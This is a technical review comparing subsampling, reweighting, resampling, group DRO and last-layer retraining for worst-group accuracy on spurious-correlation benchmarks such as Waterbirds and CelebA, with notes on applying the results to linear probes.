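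Choosing when to stop training can be difficult. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) reports that the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group can open very early, and that the test accuracy fluctuates a lot from one pass through the data to the next. The held-out sets that researchers use to pick the best pass have small groups too, such as the 182 blond men in CelebA's. The problem is worse for a probe, because holding out a fifth of the 1,000 statements about truth and negation gives only ten in each small group, and each statement accounts for ten percentage points of its group's accuracy.

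### Wider networks and more features

A year later, Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of classifier size on CelebA. They trained a ten-layer ResNet with inverse-frequency group weights and increased its width, which sets the number of channels in each layer, from 1 to 96. The narrowest network couldn't fit the training set, and its worst-group error was 12.4% in training and 25.6% on test data. As the width grew, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose to more than 60%. The average test error fell at the same time, so choosing the width by average accuracy would have meant picking one of the networks with the highest error on blond men.

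Their Waterbirds experiment is closer to a probe. They passed the photographs through a frozen ResNet-18, converted its output into between 1 and 10,000 random features, and trained a reweighted logistic regression on them. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features for 4,795 photographs. Classifiers with enough features to fit the training set perfectly had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%. The best setting had about 0.02 features per example, whereas a probe with 4,096 activations and 1,000 statements has about 4.

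Without reweighting, model size made little difference to worst-group error, which stayed above 50% on CelebA at every width and around 44% on Waterbirds. A large reweighted classifier thus did about as poorly on the worst group as an unweighted one, as the maximum-margin theory predicts.

Subsampling reversed the trend, so that wider networks did better on the worst group as well as on average. A wide network trained on 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted network, which was the narrowest, was trained on the full dataset and had a similar average error of 11.3% but a worst-group error of 25.6%.

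The subsampled network made 500 passes over its training set instead of 50, but the set was so small that the network processed only about a third as many photographs in total, so longer training doesn't explain this result. However, the comparison uses the weak default penalty, which is a poor setting for reweighting.

### When the spurious attribute is worth learning

Sagawa and colleagues used simulated data to find out when larger classifiers do worse on small groups. Each of the 3,000 training examples has 100 features that carry the label with noise of variance 100, and 100 that carry the spurious attribute with noise of variance 1. The attribute agrees with the label in 90% of the examples.

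Averaging the 100 label features predicts the label correctly about 84% of the time, while the attribute can be predicted almost perfectly from its own features. The simulation is therefore very similar to the earlier example of a truth signal and a negation rule, but with three times as much data.

A reweighted logistic regression on random features again had its lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, when it was too small to fit the training set. With many features, the error levelled off at around 55%. The large classifiers were accurate on the groups where the attribute agreed with the label and inaccurate on the others, so they had evidently learned the attribute and memorized the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute's signal with noise, larger classifiers did better on the worst group too.

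They then varied the share of examples in which label and attribute agree. The higher this share, the more a large classifier hurt the small groups. At 50%, where the groups are equal, the largest classifiers beat all the small ones. They also varied how informative the attribute's features are, measured as the noise variance of the label's features divided by that of the attribute's. Larger classifiers were worse only when this ratio was at least about 1. Making the attribute more informative had no significant effect on small classifiers, but unequal groups harmed classifiers of every size.

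This suggests that group counts alone aren't enough to judge how serious an imbalance is for a probe. If a model's activations encode negation less clearly than truth, a large probe may do well even on quite unbalanced statements. But the simulation gives all features of the same kind equal noise, and Sagawa and colleagues point out that a classifier may also rely on an attribute because it is simpler to learn.

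### A stronger penalty instead of a smaller classifier

Reducing a classifier's size or increasing its L2 penalty can stop it from fitting every exception. Sagawa and colleagues tested the penalty on the logistic regression with 10,000 random features, varying the L2 coefficient from one billionth to 100. Ordinary training did poorly on the worst group at every value, and subsampling did reasonably well at most of them. Reweighting depended heavily on the penalty. It worked best when the penalty was strong enough to prevent a perfect fit, although the average error was lowest with almost no penalty.

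The experiments scaled the regularization penalty to the number of examples, so the penalty differed between the two methods only because of the scale of the group weights. It differed by a factor of four, which is far smaller than the range tested.

On CelebA, raising the regularization coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.1 greatly reduced the worst-group error of wide reweighted networks, but the best result still came from a small network. On Waterbirds, larger classifiers did better under strong regularization.

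The experiments show that reweighting depends much more on the penalty than subsampling does. They don't show that reweighting fails when the penalty and stopping point are tuned, because the main comparison on CelebA used untuned values for both. Subsampling's lower sensitivity is an advantage for researchers who have too few held-out examples to tune either one.

### Collapse during long fine-tuning

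Sagawa and colleagues balanced groups, whereas in 2024 LaBonte and colleagues studied class balancing in pretrained networks. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a newer image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. They compared class subsampling, class-balanced resampling and upweighting the smaller class. To observe the full effect of overfitting, they trained without early stopping and, on CelebA, for about three times as many steps as usual.

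On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under resampling and weighting first rose and then collapsed, ending no higher than without balancing. This fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that the effect of weights fades as training continues. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the small group within the smaller class, though they did not test this explanation directly. With balanced classes and 20 passes through CelebA, training draws each image of a blond man about 67 times on average and each image of a non-blond person about 12 times.

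Class subsampling avoided the collapse on both datasets, but on Waterbirds it did worse than no balancing because it discarded most of the 184 landbirds on water. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had advised against class subsampling in general, but LaBonte and colleagues found that it can work well if the larger class doesn't contain a small group.

The collapse also depends on the settings. LaBonte and colleagues write that well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent it, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had obtained good results with balanced resampling on the same datasets after extensive tuning with group labels. The 2024 experiments show that standard settings and long training are risky.

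*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, extended the result to balanced groups by fine-tuning ResNet-50 and BERT. Performance collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments with both group-balanced resampling and group weights. Group weights also caused a collapse on MultiNLI and a mild decline on Waterbirds. Group subsampling did well on Waterbirds, where class subsampling fails.

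Architecture doesn't seem to matter much. LaBonte and colleagues repeated their CelebA and Waterbirds experiments with ResNet and Swin Transformer, an image network built from the same kind of layers as language models. The accuracies changed, but the methods usually ranked in the same order, and the collapse on CelebA appeared again.

### Mixture balancing

LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise between subsampling and resampling. Their method discards examples of the larger class until the ratio of larger to smaller class reaches a chosen value, such as 3 to 1, and then draws both classes equally often from what remains. The method is equivalent to subsampling when the chosen ratio is 1 to 1 and to resampling when it is the original ratio. Loffredo and colleagues use the same idea in their mixtures for support vector machines.

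On CivilComments the best ratio was 3 to 1, which keeps about 45% of the comments. Training then draws each toxic comment three times as often as each non-toxic one, down from nearly eight times under plain resampling. Worst-group accuracy was 77.6%, higher than for any of the three standard methods. On Waterbirds the best ratio was 2 to 1, which keeps about 111 of the landbirds on water, roughly twice as many as subsampling does. The mixture scored 81.1% and plain resampling 79.9%, a small difference for an average of three runs. On CelebA, plain subsampling still did best at 74.1%, although the mixture lost much less accuracy during training than resampling or weighting did.

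Discarding data matters. When LaBonte and colleagues instead kept all the data and drew the larger class twice as often as the smaller, the results were worse than with the mixture. This alternative also limits repetition, but it leaves the classes unbalanced.

Choosing the ratio doesn't always require group labels. On all three datasets, worst-class accuracy on held-out data selected the same method and ratio as worst-group accuracy. This may not work when the classes are equal in size and difficulty. In the 1,000 statements, for example, the negation rule does equally well on true and false statements, so worst-class accuracy doesn't reveal its failure on the small groups.

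Even the best class balancing left large accuracy gaps between groups. LaBonte and colleagues looked for a cause in the features of the last hidden layer. Within almost every class, the smaller group's features varied more along their main direction than the larger group's, and the class with the largest difference in variation usually had the widest accuracy gap. Part of this could be a sampling effect, because the largest variance measured in a small sample tends to be too high.

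### Model size with pretraining and balancing

Later work on larger networks has qualified the 2020 finding that larger models do worse on small groups. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet, VGG and BERT networks of many sizes without any balancing. Larger networks were never clearly worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained networks were better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Moving from an 18-layer to a 152-layer ResNet cut the worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. For networks that started from random parameters, worst-group performance did not change with size.

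This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' findings that larger models do worse when trained with group weights and that ordinary training does poorly at any size. But it suggests that pretraining changes the effect of model size, perhaps because a larger pretrained network already has better features for the label.

LaBonte and colleagues then tested model size together with class balancing, using pretrained networks with 3.4 million to about 109 million parameters. With the right balancing method for each dataset, larger networks usually had higher worst-group accuracy. The gains reached 12 percentage points among networks that fitted the training set perfectly and 40 points among those that didn't. With the wrong method, or without balancing when the classes were unequal in size, worst-group accuracy stayed level or fell as the networks grew, with the largest drop on CivilComments.

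They also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, larger networks now helped much more, whether the whole network was trained or only the final linear layer. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but didn't change the trend.

Perfectly fitting the training data doesn't alone explain these results. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept improving well past the size at which the networks first fit every training example, while on CivilComments it declined slightly. LaBonte and colleagues could not explain why. On MultiNLI, BERT did not fit the training data perfectly at any size they tried, but the largest models had much higher worst-group accuracy than the smallest.

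## Comparisons on shared benchmarks

The controlled experiments show how weighting can fail, but many of them fixed the training settings in advance. A benchmark comparison can tune the settings for each method separately. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues did this in 2021, group subsampling and group-balanced resampling performed about equally well. Later comparisons with less tuning have mostly favoured subsampling, although the benchmarks are too noisy to rank methods that score within two or three points of each other.

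### Seven methods and 7,000 training runs

In 2021, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared ordinary training, subsampling and resampling (each used to balance either classes or groups), and two more elaborate methods, group DRO and Just Train Twice. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, L2 penalty, batch size and any settings specific to the method, and trained each combination five times. They picked the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data.

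Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, minimizes the loss under the least favourable weighting of the groups:

$$\min_f\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g\,L_g(f),\qquad q_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g=1.$$

As training proceeds, Group DRO multiplies each weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Keeping every $q_g$ at one over the number of groups would instead give reweighting. With $\eta=0.1$, the value in this comparison, if one group's loss stays 2 above another's, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by 22% at every step and about sevenfold in ten steps. Weight therefore shifts to groups whose current loss is high, whether or not they are small.

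Just Train Twice briefly trains a first classifier, then trains a second with the misclassified examples repeated. The method relies on those errors being mostly exceptions to the spurious pattern. Whether they are depends on how long the first classifier trains, so that length must also be tuned. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 1, 5 and 10 passes on CelebA and 40 to 60 on Waterbirds.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over the five runs.

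| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| Class-balanced resampling | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
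| Group-balanced resampling | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

Group subsampling and group-balanced resampling differ by 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.5 points given the spread between runs, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Group DRO averages about two points more, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it averages 81.3%, the same as group-balanced resampling and about a point less than group subsampling. Just Train Twice barely improves on ordinary training, and the much simpler class-balanced resampling does two points better.

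### What happens without careful tuning

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues then made the selection harder in two ways. In one test they allowed only weakly regularized models, with no early stopping and the smallest L2 penalty (0.0001). In the other they chose the settings and stopping point by average accuracy on the held-out data, which requires no group labels. Subtracting the losses they report from the averages above gives these worst-group accuracies:

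| Method | Full tuning | Weak regularization | No group labels for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5 | 64.1 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 64.2 | 54.4 |
| Class-balanced resampling | 76.2 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 61.1 | 45.2 |
| Group-balanced resampling | 78.4 | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 77.3 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 70.2 | 65.6 |

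With weak regularization, group subsampling loses only 1.5 points, while group-balanced resampling loses 12. The theory of perfectly fitted training sets predicts this difference. It also appears in the training curves, where resampling and group DRO often peak early and then decline, while group subsampling stays fairly level.

When models are selected without group labels, group subsampling drops 10.4 points and group-balanced resampling drops 17.2. Just Train Twice drops 19.7, although it is meant to work without group labels. Ordinary training with group labels for the held-out data reaches 73.5%, which beats every method that lacks those held-out labels, including methods with group labels for the whole training set. Someone who can record the attribute for only some examples should therefore start with the held-out ones.

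The best settings also differ between the methods. Among the five best combinations for each dataset, resampling typically used a lower learning rate than subsampling and an L2 penalty 6 to 40 times stronger. Both methods are fairly insensitive to these settings. The fifth-best combination scored only about 1.5 points below the best on average, compared with nearly 8 points for class-balanced resampling. Far fewer than 50 trials would therefore probably be enough to tune either method.

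The same paper includes a small simulation based on Sagawa and colleagues' model with core, spurious and noise features. Subsampling led to a classifier that relied on the core feature. Resampling did too, but only if training stopped at the right time.

Subsampling also shortens each pass through the training data. The median pass took 5 minutes with group subsampling, 33 with group-balanced resampling, 39 with ordinary training or group DRO, and 74 with Just Train Twice. The saving in total training time depends on the number of passes. On CelebA, the best subsampled network trained for about eight passes and the best resampled one for about six, but subsampling processed 22 times fewer photographs. On Waterbirds, the best subsampled network trained for 175 passes, compared with three for the best resampled one, and processed nearly three times as many photographs.

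### Two results that need explaining

Group DRO reached 78.0% on MultiNLI, and no other method reached 70%. This is unlikely to be chance, because Sagawa and colleagues reported 77.7% for group DRO in 2019. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too blunt for this dataset. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a classifier has to learn other features anyway, and subsampling discards 96% of the pairs to remove a link between negation and the label that affects few of them. Group DRO, by contrast, can shift weight away from a group once the loss there has fallen. The only direct illustration Youbi Idrissi and colleagues give is one sentence pair, which they call cherry-picked.

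The groups may also differ in difficulty. Equal weights give every group the same influence, but high worst-group accuracy requires similar error rates across groups, and a harder group may need more than an equal share of the weight to achieve that. In that case, upweighting the small groups by a tuned factor might close part of the gap. None of the seven methods does this with known groups, so the comparison doesn't test it.

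The failure of class subsampling is harder to explain. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suspect that it discards too many examples from groups that are already small, which is consistent with the Waterbirds result. But class subsampling did worst on CivilComments, where it keeps every toxic comment and about 11,600 non-toxic comments that mention an identity. LaBonte and colleagues later found class subsampling stable on that dataset, so the 51.2% may be partly due to the settings.

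Class subsampling's result on MultiNLI shows how noisy the whole table is. The three classes there are almost equal in size, so class subsampling discards just 309 of the 206,175 pairs and is practically the same as ordinary training. Yet it scored 2.7 points lower, more than three standard errors based on the spread between runs. The random search probably found better hyperparameters for ordinary training. The error bars don't include this variation, so gaps of two or three points on a single dataset are weak evidence of a difference between methods.

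### Does early-stopped resampling amount to subsampling?

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues offer a reason why resampling and subsampling perform so similarly. Resampling draws with replacement, and after $k$ draws from a group of $N$ examples, the expected number of different examples is

$$N\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac1N\big)^k\Big).$$

If training stops early, the network has trained on every example in the small groups many times, but on only some of the examples in the large groups. For CelebA, the best network reportedly stopped training after three passes, having seen 44% of the majority examples.

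That percentage is too low. The formula gives 44% after one pass and about 83% after three. According to the paper's list of settings, the best network trained for 6.2 passes on average, which brings the figure to about 97%. The argument works better for Waterbirds, where three passes cover about 64% of the landbirds on land, and for MultiNLI, where two passes cover about two thirds of the pairs without a negation.

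Even in that case, early stopping only loosely resembles subsampling. Subsampling keeps 56 landbirds on land, while the early-stopped network trained on about 2,250 of them and trained on each waterbird on land about 64 times. Early stopping more likely helps because it ends training before the network has memorized the 56 waterbirds on land.

### Comparisons since 2021

Yang and colleagues published a larger comparison, SubpopBench, in 2023. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reprints some of its results, including those for MetaShift, a dataset of cat and dog photographs in which the attribute is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

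| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% |
| Resampling | 77.7% | 87.4% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 85.6% |

Resampling again comes within two points of group DRO, and both do much better than ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA. The reprinted table has no subsampling row and lists the resampling method only as "ReSample", so it is unclear whether the method balances groups or classes. Park and colleagues also ran their own test on coloured digits, where resampling scored 72.2%, group DRO 73.1% and ordinary training 30.9%.

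In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compare subsampling, resampling and 16 other methods on six text datasets. In three of the datasets, the attribute is which of two sources a text came from, such as two hospitals for clinical notes. In the others, it is the patient's sex, the genre of the text or a mention of race. They sampled the training data so that label and attribute went together in 80% of the examples, and reversed the link in the test data. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings for BERT, then did five final runs with the best one.

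Ordinary training averaged 48% over the six datasets, upsampling (which corresponds to group-balanced resampling) 60%, and group subsampling 64%. The two balancing methods tied on the two smallest datasets, which have 1,697 and 2,162 examples, including validation and test examples. Subsampling led by three to seven points on the other four. LISA, which trains on blends of two examples, was the best of the other methods and did as well as upsampling. Tan and colleagues point out that LISA also evens out the groups, and cite a suggestion by Teney and colleagues that this may be the real source of its gains.

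Each score is evidently the accuracy on the worse of the two attribute values, not the usual worst-group accuracy, since the scores vary steadily with the proportions of the test set and accuracy within a combination of label and attribute would not. The toolkit's version of group DRO also forms its groups from the attribute alone, so it can't single out the exceptions to the link between attribute and label. Its score of 48%, no better than ordinary training, therefore doesn't count against the original method. Just Train Twice also scored 48%, but its settings were chosen on validation data that contained the same link as the training data, which didn't reward removing the model's reliance on that link. Subsampling did best under this unhelpful selection rule, much as it had in 2021 when there were no group labels for choosing settings.

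In the same experiments, Tan and colleagues measured how well each classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones within a single source, where the source can't help. On the three datasets with two sources, upsampling averaged 0.76 on this measure, ordinary training 0.74 and subsampling 0.73 (a perfect ranking scores 1). Subsampling seems to remove more of a classifier's reliance on the source, but the classifier also seems to learn slightly less about the label because data is discarded.

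### Adding back the majority

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, propose a way to choose a small training set without group labels. One of their baselines uses group labels and is close to subsampling. It keeps every example whose spurious attribute disagrees with its label and fills the rest of a fixed quota with random majority examples. They trained on subsets of different sizes with class weights, using the same number of steps for each size, and on the full data with inverse group weights. The benchmark UrbanCars-B consists of city and country cars on matching or mismatched backgrounds. The results are averages of three runs without tuning or early stopping.

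| Training set | Share of exceptions | Waterbirds | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the data | 50% | 92.7% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 25% | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| 40% | 12.5% | 86.6% | 76.3% |
| All | 5% | 81.2% | 66.0% |
| All, with group weights | 5% | 90.0% | 74.5% |

Adding majority examples lowered worst-group accuracy every time. Group weights recovered most of the loss on Waterbirds but only about half on UrbanCars-B. The lack of tuning probably disadvantaged the weights.

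The Waterbirds subset also shows that balancing doesn't require all four groups to be the same size. It has about 480 photographs, with about 184 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on each background, so the background carries no information about the type of bird. Class weights correct for the larger number of landbirds. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest would keep only 224 photographs.

On the other two datasets, the 10% quota is a poor match for the number of exceptions. In MetaShift, the quota contains only exceptions, which reverses the spurious link, and accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 75.7% for group weights on all the data. Raising the quota to 40%, which made exceptions 42% of the examples, increased accuracy to 78.7%. A set of coloured digits has only 257 exceptions among 52,808 images, so even the 10% quota is 95% majority examples. Accuracy there was 71.7%, with a standard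 deviation of nearly 14 points, compared with 81.5% for group weights. Discarding data beat weighting on the three datasets where it nearly balanced the groups.

The ranking of the methods has therefore been fairly consistent on new datasets. Balancing groups beats ordinary training almost everywhere, and subsampling does at least as well as weighting or resampling when it actually balances the groups. The tuning rule mainly changes the size of the gap, which is close to zero after a thorough search. The ranking has been tested less on new architectures, because nearly all these comparisons used fine-tuned ResNets or BERT.

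### An unstable baseline

How much balancing appears to help depends heavily on how well the ordinary training baseline is tuned. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists far lower scores for ordinary training than the 2021 comparison does.

| Results from | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
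|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | 79.7% | 86.9% |
| SubpopBench, in Park and colleagues | 69.1% | 78.6% | 62.6% | 89.0% |
| Jo and colleagues | 62.6% | 90.6% | 47.7% | 89.3% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO's advantage is 1.6 points in one paper and 28 in another. Selection with group labels probably explains much of the difference, since ordinary training lost 15.6 points in the 2021 ablation when selection did not use them. A new method can look much stronger against a baseline of 62.6% than against one of 85.5%.

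In the newest results, the method of Jo and colleagues reaches 90.9% on Waterbirds, 90.4% on CelebA and 71.0% on CivilComments, compared with 89.1%, 85.6% and 71.8% for group subsampling in 2021, though the tuning differs. The one sizeable gain is on CelebA, but the new method needs group labels only for the validation data.

This method is also a form of reweighting, which gives a training example more weight the better its features match those of validation examples from the small groups. Averaged over each group, the weights are close to inverse frequencies, except for the smallest groups. Landbirds on water get 6.3 (the inverse-frequency weight is 6.5), but waterbirds on land get 10 instead of 21, and CelebA's blond men get 13 instead of 29. This fits the argument of Holstege and colleagues that inverse-frequency weights are too strong for small samples, but doesn't prove it, because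 the weights also vary a great deal within each group.

### Small groups and wrong labels

The worst groups in the test sets are so small that most of these comparisons are imprecise. On CelebA, group DRO's lead over group-balanced resampling in 2021 was 2.6 points, or about five of the 180 blond men in the test set. Some of the sampling error cancels because both methods are tested on the same photographs. But researchers have been comparing methods on those 180 photographs since 2019, and some methods may have won only because they happen to suit them.

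Wrong labels do the most damage in small groups. Jo and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains mislabelled examples without saying how many, but even a low rate would matter. If 1% of the 3,498 landbirds on land had the label "waterbird", they would add 35 false members to a training group that has only 56 in total. Every balancing method would then give these errors as much emphasis as the real exceptions. Just Train Twice has the same weakness, because its first classifier cannot distinguish mislabelled examples from real exceptions.

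Jo and colleagues tested how label noise affects group DRO by flipping training labels at random. With 10% of the labels wrong, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% to 72.9%, and with 30% wrong it fell to 52.2%. If the groups follow the recorded labels, a 10% error rate puts about 350 landbirds into the waterbirds-on-land group, which would have only 50 real waterbirds. They did not test subsampling or plain reweighting, but both would use the same contaminated group. For a probe, checking the labels of minority-group examples by hand before balancing may be worthwhile.

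Youbi Idrissi and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the benchmarks. Group subsampling reached 89.1% on Waterbirds with 224 training photographs, so either the task is too easy or the other methods make poor use of the remaining 4,571. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and probably needed little new data to tell the birds apart. Discarding 95% of the examples could hurt performance much more on a task for which the network still has to learn its features.

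## Experiments that retrain only the final linear layer

Training a whole network changes its features and its classifier together, so a comparison of balancing methods can't show which of the two improved. Last-layer retraining separates them by freezing a trained network and fitting a new linear classifier on the features it computes just before its output.

Retraining the final layer is almost the same task as fitting a probe. For Waterbirds, the new classifier typically learns from about 500 photographs with 2,048 features each, so the feature-to-example ratio δ is about 4, as it is for the probe with 4,096 activations and 1,000 statements. The main difference is that the features in most of these experiments come from a network already trained on the labels the new classifier has to predict, whereas a language model has usually not been trained on a probe's labels.

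### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced the best-known version, deep feature reweighting. Despite its name, it balances the groups by subsampling:

1. Train a network on the full, unbalanced training set with ordinary training and no early stopping.
2. Run held-out examples with known groups through the frozen network, save their features, and rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
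3. Keep every example of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of every other group.
4. Fit a logistic regression on this set from scratch, with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random samples and average the coefficients.

The L1 penalty adds $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$ to the loss. Unlike an L2 penalty, it sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which is useful when there are more features than examples. Its strength is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the classifier on half of the held-out data, picked the strength that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half, and refitted on all the held-out data. Averaging the coefficients of linear classifiers is the same as averaging their scores, so step 5 is the under-bagging that Takahashi analysed.

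The held-out data come from the benchmarks' validation sets. The smallest group there has 133 photographs in Waterbirds and 182 in CelebA, so each logistic regression trains on 532 or 728 examples. Worst-group test accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
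| Group DRO on the whole network | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, deep feature reweighting comes within half a point of group DRO, which needs group labels for the entire training set. Average accuracy is four to five points lower than with ordinary training, except on MultiNLI, where it is about the same. Both methods would gain less over the better-tuned baseline of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues.

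The L1 penalty and averaging over subsamples both improved accuracy. Without the penalty, accuracy dropped to 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA. On CelebA, accuracy was about 85% with one subsample and 88.6% with an average over three, and using more than three added little.

### Why a few hundred examples are enough

Ordinary training can leave the relevant information in the features even when the classifier uses it poorly. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds and found that replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network that had seen no birds on atypical backgrounds in training, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94.0%. They also found that a network's score for a photograph was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A new linear classifier can therefore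 keep the bird's contribution and drop most of the background's.

Retraining more of the network didn't help. On Waterbirds, retraining the last two layers did as well as retraining only the last, while retraining every layer from scratch on the same small balanced set gave 35.6%.

The retraining examples have to be new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the training data instead, accuracy was 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments, 8 and 12 points lower than with new examples. They argue that the network has already fitted the exceptions in its training set, so the features of those exceptions no longer resemble the features of new ones. To check this, they removed the small groups from the network's training data and used them only for retraining. Accuracy rose to 89.0% and 66.5%, even though the network had been trained on fewer kinds of example.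 Probes mostly avoid this problem because the language model hasn't fitted the probe's labels.

### Balancing only the classes

Deep feature reweighting needs group labels for the retraining set. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested last-layer retraining without these labels. They used half of each validation set, a fixed L2 penalty, and balanced resampling instead of subsampling.

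| Retraining set | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not balanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

(The CivilComments scores are higher than in the previous table partly because this version merges the identity categories into a single attribute.)

Class balancing achieves on average 94% of the worst-group accuracy of group balancing, compared with 76% for no balancing, but the four datasets behind that average differ in how they are imbalanced. The Waterbirds validation set already has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds within each class, so balancing the classes removes the only remaining imbalance. In CivilComments, the classes are very unequal and the attribute is only weakly linked to the label. CelebA is imbalanced both between and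 within classes, and class balancing solves about two thirds of the problem. MultiNLI starts with equal classes, so class balancing gains nothing. The 1,000 statements about truth and negation also have equal classes, so the 94% average does not apply to them.

LaBonte and colleagues also measured how many worst-group examples are needed for retraining. They started from a group-balanced set, then replaced part of the worst group with examples from the other group in the same class, which kept the total and the class balance constant. For CelebA, the balanced set had 92 faces per group. Cutting the worst group to a quarter left 23 blond men and 161 blond women, with the 184 non-blond faces unchanged.

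Across the four datasets, that first quarter of the worst-group data produced 67% of the total gain over ordinary training. Some of this gain came from balancing the classes, which were unbalanced in ordinary training. CelebA and CivilComments, which have the most unequal classes, improved considerably even with very few worst-group examples. The Waterbirds results were erratic below 20%, where fewer than ten worst-group photographs remained. Still, the experiment suggests that a ratio of 7 to 1 within a class is far less harmful than having no exceptions, and that the first few dozen exceptions help the most.

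### Does retraining help for any reason besides balance?

In the 2023 paper, LaBonte and colleagues split each dataset at random, trained a network on 95% of it with balanced classes, and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, also with balanced classes. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than with class-balanced training on all the data, even though both parts had the same group imbalance. It fell only on MultiNLI. The researchers called the gain a "free lunch" but did not explain its cause.

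Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all the training examples in a class can converge to the class average late in training. Large groups dominate that average, so the final layer would learn a boundary that favors those groups. Features of held-out examples don't collapse. They reasoned that retraining on those features would lead towards the maximum-margin classifier, which has good worst-group accuracy under some conditions that Chaudhuri and colleagues had worked out.

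They tested each part of this. For the collapse, they tracked

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{+}\big),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ the covariance of the features within classes, $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the class averages and $\Sigma_B^{+}$ its pseudoinverse. Full collapse would bring this number to zero. It fell in the first few passes and then levelled off, and it was still well above zero after more than three times the usual training length on all four datasets. The values for training and held-out features stayed within a factor of ten of each other.

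The results also did not support the part about margins. After ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained layer was still far from the maximum-margin classifier, as expected from the logarithmic convergence rate of Soudry and colleagues. A group's smallest margin in the retraining set also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with a correlation below 0.3 for every group in Waterbirds and close to zero in CivilComments.

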